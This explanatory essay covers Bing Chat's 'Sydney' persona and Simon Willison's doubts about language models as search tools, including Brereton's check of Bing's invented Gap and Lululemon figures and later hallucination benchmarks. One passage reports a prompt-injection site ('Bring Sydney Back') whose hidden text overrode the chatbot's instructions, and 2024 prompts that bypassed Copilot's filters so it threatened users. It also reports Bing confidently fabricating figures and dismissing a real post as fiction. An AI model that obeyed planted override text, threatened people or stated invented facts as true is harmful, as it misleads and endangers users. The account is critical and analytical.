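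Another user in the thread wrote that the bot "either needs to be removed or fixed completely," according to Semafor's *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft's rogue chatbot Sydney*. The customer service representative who replied did not understand the thread and asked whether it was a Bing issue. Willison guessed that the thread was "so weirdly incomprehensible" that nobody passed it on to the people in charge.

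Parakhin's account fits that guess. He wrote on Twitter that Sydney had run for a year in several markets, mostly India and Indonesia, with "literally zero negative feedback of this type." The thread proves that there had been such feedback, but not that it had reached him. When Fortune asked about Gupta's exchange, Microsoft declined to comment.

If Gupta was using one of the earlier models that Microsoft mentioned, the complaint would be a poor guide to how GPT-4 would behave. But Keach Hagey later reported in the Wall Street Journal that Microsoft had also begun testing an early GPT-4 in India by that winter, so Gupta may have used much the same system that Roose did.

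The complaint also weakens one of Microsoft's defenses, made by both Scott and Mehdi, that the company could find such problems only by letting the public use the chatbot. That may be true, but Microsoft had already let the public use it in India, and a user there had reported the problem, but the company failed to read the complaints.

### Sydney after February 2023

A Twitter user soon gave Bing Chat a link to Willison's post and remarked that, according to the article, the chatbot had thought the year was 2022. The chatbot looked up the page, called it "a fictional story written by Simon Willison," and said he had invented the conversation for entertainment. It added that he wrote that it was 2022 because he had put a fake date on the post. The post carried the correct date, so the chatbot made a new mistake about the year while denying the old one. Willison added the exchange to the end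 of his post and gave Bing "the final word."

That effect depended on a search and lasted for one conversation. Gwern predicted a more permanent effect, because every article, tweet and transcript about Sydney would end up in training text and teach future models the character. He expected that anyone could then call it up by name, even in a model unconnected to Microsoft.

The character first came back in Bing Chat itself. Willison had predicted on 17 February that someone would soon get around the new restrictions, and in the spring Cristiano Giardina built a website called "Bring Sydney Back." The site contained hidden text that overrode the chatbot's instructions when the chatbot read it through Microsoft's Edge browser. In February 2024 users found prompts that made the chatbot, by then renamed Copilot, threaten them and demand worship. Microsoft replied that people had deliberately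 bypassed its safety filters. Many users thought Sydney had returned, but neither case is a good test of Gwern's prediction, because Microsoft may still have been using the model that originally produced Sydney.

Llama 3.1 is a better test because Meta built it. In August 2024 a Twitter user called xlr8harder showed that the largest version could play Sydney convincingly, with a rant about Roose. This was the base model, which Meta had trained to continue text but not yet to act as an assistant. Such a model will imitate almost any character that its training text describes well, so the demonstration confirms that Llama had learned about Sydney, but not that the persona would emerge unprompted in an ordinary conversation.

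Nobody has traced Llama's imitation to particular pages. Willison's post is a plausible contributor because he typed out conversations that had circulated mainly as screenshots, and text is much easier to collect for training. Roose was more certain that his own work had influenced language models. In *How I Improved My Tainted Reputation With Chatbots* (2024), he wrote that they had come to see him as a threat because of his reporting on Sydney.

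## Willison's doubts about language models as search tools

Most of Willison's post is about Bing Chat's hostile replies, but he began and ended it by complaining that the chatbot made things up. Microsoft's limits on conversation length did not address this problem. In his 17 February update, after the limits took effect, Willison wrote that he still wouldn't trust the chatbot to summarize search results without "occasional extremely convincing fabrications."

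### The argument about truth and prediction

Willison wanted a search engine that could run its own searches and answer questions from the results, which he thought would be "incredibly useful." Language models seemed at first to be able to do this. He doubted them because a model completes a text in a statistically likely way and, he wrote, has no concept of truth. He borrowed an example from Murray Shanahan, one of the researchers behind the role-play account of chatbots. A model completes "The first man on the moon was" with "Neil Armstrong," and "Twinkle twinkle" with "little star." It produces both completions in the same way, though only the first states a fact.

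Willison concluded that confabulation was "fundamental to how a language model works" and that developers could not easily fix it. He also did not see how a program so good at writing stories and poems could keep fiction separate from fact. He called a search engine that invented financial figures "pretty much a worst-case scenario" for the technology. His hunch, "as an enthusiastic amateur," was that a reliable search tool would need "another set of models" alongside the language model to work out how facts fit together and tell fact from fiction. He thought these models might arrive within a month or take ten years.

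Willison's argument is weakest where it infers that a model is unreliable because it has no concept of truth. A model without that concept can still be right nearly all the time, as long as the true continuation is also the likely one, as in the Neil Armstrong example. Search results ought to help, because a figure in the retrieved text should be by far the most likely one for the model to write. The argument therefore shows that errors are possible, but only testing can show how common they are. Willison's best evidence was a case in which Bing had the right numbers available and still got them wrong.

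### Checking Bing's answers

The case came from Dmitri Brereton, an independent AI researcher who checked Microsoft's launch demonstration against its sources. The AI Incident Database, a public archive of AI failures, reprinted his article, *Bing AI Can't Be Trusted* (2023). In the demonstration, Bing summarized a quarterly report from the clothing company Gap, then compared Gap with the sportswear company Lululemon. Brereton had expected summarizing a document to be trivial for AI by then.

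| Item | Bing's answer | Correct answer, according to Brereton |
|---|---|---|
| Gap, adjusted operating margin | 5.9% | 3.9% |
| Gap, adjusted earnings per share | $0.42 | $0.71 |
| Gap, expected change in annual sales | Up by low double digits | Down by mid-single digits |
| Lululemon, gross margin | 58.7% | 55.9% |
| Lululemon, operating margin | 20.7% | 19% |
| Lululemon, earnings per share | $1.65 | $2.00 |

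Brereton could not find the 5.9 percent or the $0.42 anywhere in Gap's document. Bing also made subtler errors, such as giving Gap's gross margin adjusted for certain charges as 37.4 percent, which was actually the unadjusted figure. It got several other figures right, including Gap's net sales and Lululemon's cash and inventory. A reader could not have told the correct numbers from the invented ones without opening the reports, which would have left little use for the summary.

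Microsoft had chosen these examples, and Willison found it "baffling" that nobody seemed to have checked them. The Sydney document included a rule that the chatbot use only facts from the search results. If that rule was already in force for the demonstration, it didn't work.

Brereton's vacuum cleaner example turned out to be less damning than it first appeared. Bing had listed noise and a short, 16-foot cord as drawbacks of a Bissell handheld vacuum. Brereton objected that the vacuum had no cord, and Willison repeated this in his post. Willison later added a correction, with "apologies to Bing," because Bissell also sold a version with a 16-foot cord. Brereton acknowledged the corded version in a note, but pointed out that Bing had cited a page about the cordless one.

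Bing made an error of omission when it called a Mexico City bar "rustic and charming" without mentioning that it was one of the city's oldest gay bars.

Microsoft said it was aware of Brereton's report and had "analyzed its findings" to improve the service, according to the television station KEYT. Microsoft fared better than Google, which lost billions of dollars in market value over a single mistake in its own AI demonstration, as Gordon (2023) recalled in Fortune. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Can ChatGPT-like Generative Models Guarantee Factual Accuracy?*, examined both companies' demonstrations and found numerous mistakes.

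Nick Diakopoulos, a professor of computational journalism at Northwestern University, tested Bing on news questions in February 2023. He found factual errors in 7 of 15 answers, according to Roblog's *Can We Trust Search Engines with Generative AI?* (2023). Some answers also cited news outlets for claims missing from the linked articles, which gave the answers what Diakopoulos called "unwarranted credibility." Willison (2023) linked to the test on 18 February and highlighted one error: Bing had dated a train derailment in Ohio to 9 February instead of 3 February. He thought news was a great test for AI summaries because recent stories may have few or conflicting sources.

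The sample had only 15 answers, so the true error rate on such questions could plausibly have been anywhere from about 25 to 70 percent. But a larger study soon confirmed the problem with citations. Three Stanford researchers, Nelson Liu, Tianyi Zhang and Percy Liang, audited Bing Chat and three rival services in February and March 2023, according to Axios' *Chat-based search flunks the "show your work" test* (2023). Half of the responses lacked supporting citations and a quarter of the citations were off point, according to Stanford HAI's *Generative Search Engines* (2023). These figures measure whether a reader could verify an answer, and an unsupported answer may still be true.

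### The case for using it anyway

Mikhail Parakhin, the Microsoft executive who had explained the hostile replies to Willison, described the chatbot much as the post did. It "tries to produce the highest probability continuation," he wrote in a comment that Willison quoted on 24 February. But he saw this as partly a strength, writing "Hallucinations = creativity." Microsoft could clamp down on hallucinations, he said, but the result would be "super-boring" because the chatbot would keep answering "I don't know" or just read out the search results, which were sometimes wrong too. He thought the real fault was its tone of voice, and that it shouldn't sound so confident when it was unsure.

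This defense is reasonable for a chatbot that writes poems but weaker for Gap's earnings, where nobody wants creativity and the right answer was in the document. In his point about tone, Parakhin also concedes much of Willison's complaint that models state their inventions "with extreme confidence."

By then, Willison had used Bing Chat himself and liked it much more than his post would suggest. "It's really good," he wrote, and he found it "massively more interesting than ChatGPT" because it could search. He asked it who would win a debate on AI ethics between himself and Andy Baio, another programmer and blogger. Bing summarized their shared concerns about AI image generators and suggested that "maybe they would agree more than disagree," which he thought was spot on. It also listed a question about keeping such images safe and "respectful of human dignity" that he didn't think either of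 them had raised.

Willison caught the mistake because the answer was about him. Almost anyone else would have missed it, since it sounded like something the two might have said. He had spotted some of Bing's errors, but he worried that he had missed others and that some "made-up factoid" might already be in his memory.

He was also uncomfortable with the idea that the tool was fine for him but too dangerous for "regular people." He thought that position was elitist and needed more support than a hunch that others would misuse the tool. Social media and ordinary search were full of inaccuracies too. He wanted to know how quickly people could learn that an AI's answer might be nonsense, and he called for "real research" into it.

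His post of 24 February also raised a new doubt about whether any summary could be reliable, because leaving out details means replacing them with "something new." That goes too far, since a summary can omit details without adding anything false. The Mexico City bar better illustrates the danger, because a description can be entirely accurate and the reader can still miss the most relevant fact.

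### Models that search while they reason

In January 2024 Willison was using the AI search service Perplexity every day and thought it was beating Microsoft and Google "at their own game." Perplexity had built its own search index and ran on variants of two openly available language models. He did not mention a separate model for judging facts.

The bigger change in his opinion came in April 2025, when he wrote in *AI assisted search-based research actually works now* (Willison, 2025) that such systems had "finally crossed the line into being genuinely useful." He also judged the 2023 versions more harshly than he had after his first few days with Bing, calling them "promising but very disappointing" because they made up so many details that were not in the search results.

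Willison gave most of the credit to OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, reasoning models that work through a problem in writing before they answer. Bing Chat had searched first and then composed its reply, while the new models could search in the middle of their reasoning and search again if the results were not good enough. When Willison asked o4-mini to update some code to use Google's recommended software library, without naming it, the model found the library and its instructions and returned working code after 21 seconds. He had not yet noticed a hallucination, though he had been using these models for only about a week.

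In September Willison followed this with *GPT-5 Thinking in ChatGPT (aka Research Goblin) is shockingly good at search* (2025). He wrote that "Don't use chatbots as search engines" had been great advice for years but no longer was. When he asked for the official name of the University of Cambridge, the model had the answer from its training but checked it on the web anyway. Asked which British supermarkets are the fanciest, it ran 7 searches and consulted 27 pages in about a minute. He found that it nearly always did better than he would have in the same time. It still made mistakes, including a useless map of some vaults in Exeter, and he called it "not entirely trustworthy."

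Neither of these posts returned to the condition he had set in 2023, which the new systems mostly bypassed. Developers had trained language models to reason and let them search repeatedly, but nobody had added a separate kind of model with a real understanding of facts. The closest thing to his "another set of models" was a research tool from the AI company Anthropic, which Willison wrote about in June 2025. In that system, one model plans the work and sends others to search in parallel, but they are all language models.

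His condition can also be read more loosely, as requiring some part of the system to judge what to believe. On that reading, the new models partly met it. Willison suspected that earlier tools had failed because the web is full of junk, and that the new ones were the first to cross a "gullibility-resistance threshold." Unreliable sources were not the only problem in 2023, however, since Bing made errors about Gap even though there was nothing wrong with Gap's report.

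Language models still have difficulty judging sources. Anthropic's testers noticed that early versions of its tool tended to choose low-quality pages written to rank well in search engines over academic papers, so the company added advice on source quality to the prompts. In September 2025 Willison discussed an example from digital literacy expert Mike Caulfield, in which Google's AI mode usually handled a common piece of misinformation correctly but occasionally repeated it. Willison pointed out that the wrong answers accurately summarized pages that contained misinformation, so they were not hallucinations. Users can catch some of these errors by checking where the model searched, so Willison trusted Google's tools less when they hid their searches.

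### How often models still make things up

In *AA-Omniscience*, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) at Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, measured how often models guess when they don't know an answer. They gave 36 models 6,000 difficult questions on subjects such as law, health and software, without web search or other tools, and told them to answer only if they were confident. The "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not fully correct, including partial answers and refusals. OpenAI's GPT-5, at a high reasoning setting, answered 39 percent of the questions correctly and had a hallucination rate of 81 percent, so it got about half of all the questions wrong. Only three models gave more right answers than wrong ones.

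The best models did far better a year later. In late 2026 Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* listed rates of 4 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11 percent for Gemini 4 Carbon. Carbon also had the highest overall score, and its figures imply that it answered about 59 percent of questions correctly and 5 percent incorrectly. Other leading models still guessed often. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had a rate of 51 percent at maximum effort, down from 92 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The new version of the test dropped questions that had become too easy, so its scores can't be compared directly with those from 2025.

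These results count against the strongest form of Willison's 2023 argument. A model that declines to answer most of the questions it would get wrong must have some usable information about whether its answers are likely to be correct, whether or not that amounts to a concept of truth. Jackson and colleagues attributed much of the problem to tests that reward guessing and so encourage overconfidence during training. If they are right, developers can reduce confabulation more than Willison expected. Parakhin's warning about constant "I don't know" answers is only partly right. Carbon failed to give a full answer to more than a third of the questions, but they were chosen to be hard, and it still ranked first.

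The test allows no searching, so it doesn't measure how often an AI search tool misreports what it finds. A study by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union comes closer to measuring this. Journalists in 18 countries examined more than 3,000 answers about the news from four AI assistants, according to Tech Brew's *News summaries from AI chatbots have major accuracy problems* (2025). They found a significant problem in 45 percent of the answers, including faulty sourcing in 31 percent and factual errors in 20 percent.

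That October 2025 study appeared weeks after Willison called GPT-5's searches "competent." He always chose the slower Thinking model and mostly asked about things that made him curious, so his experience may not be typical. The broadcasters were also checking news, which he had considered a hard test in 2023.

In 2023, Willison feared that he would miss a language model's inventions. In May 2026, he quoted an editors' note about a New York Times reporter who had missed one. The reporter's article attributed a remark to Pierre Poilievre, the leader of Canada's Conservatives. The remark was an AI tool's summary of his views, which the tool had presented as a quotation. The Times replaced it with words from a speech Poilievre had given and said the reporter should have checked.
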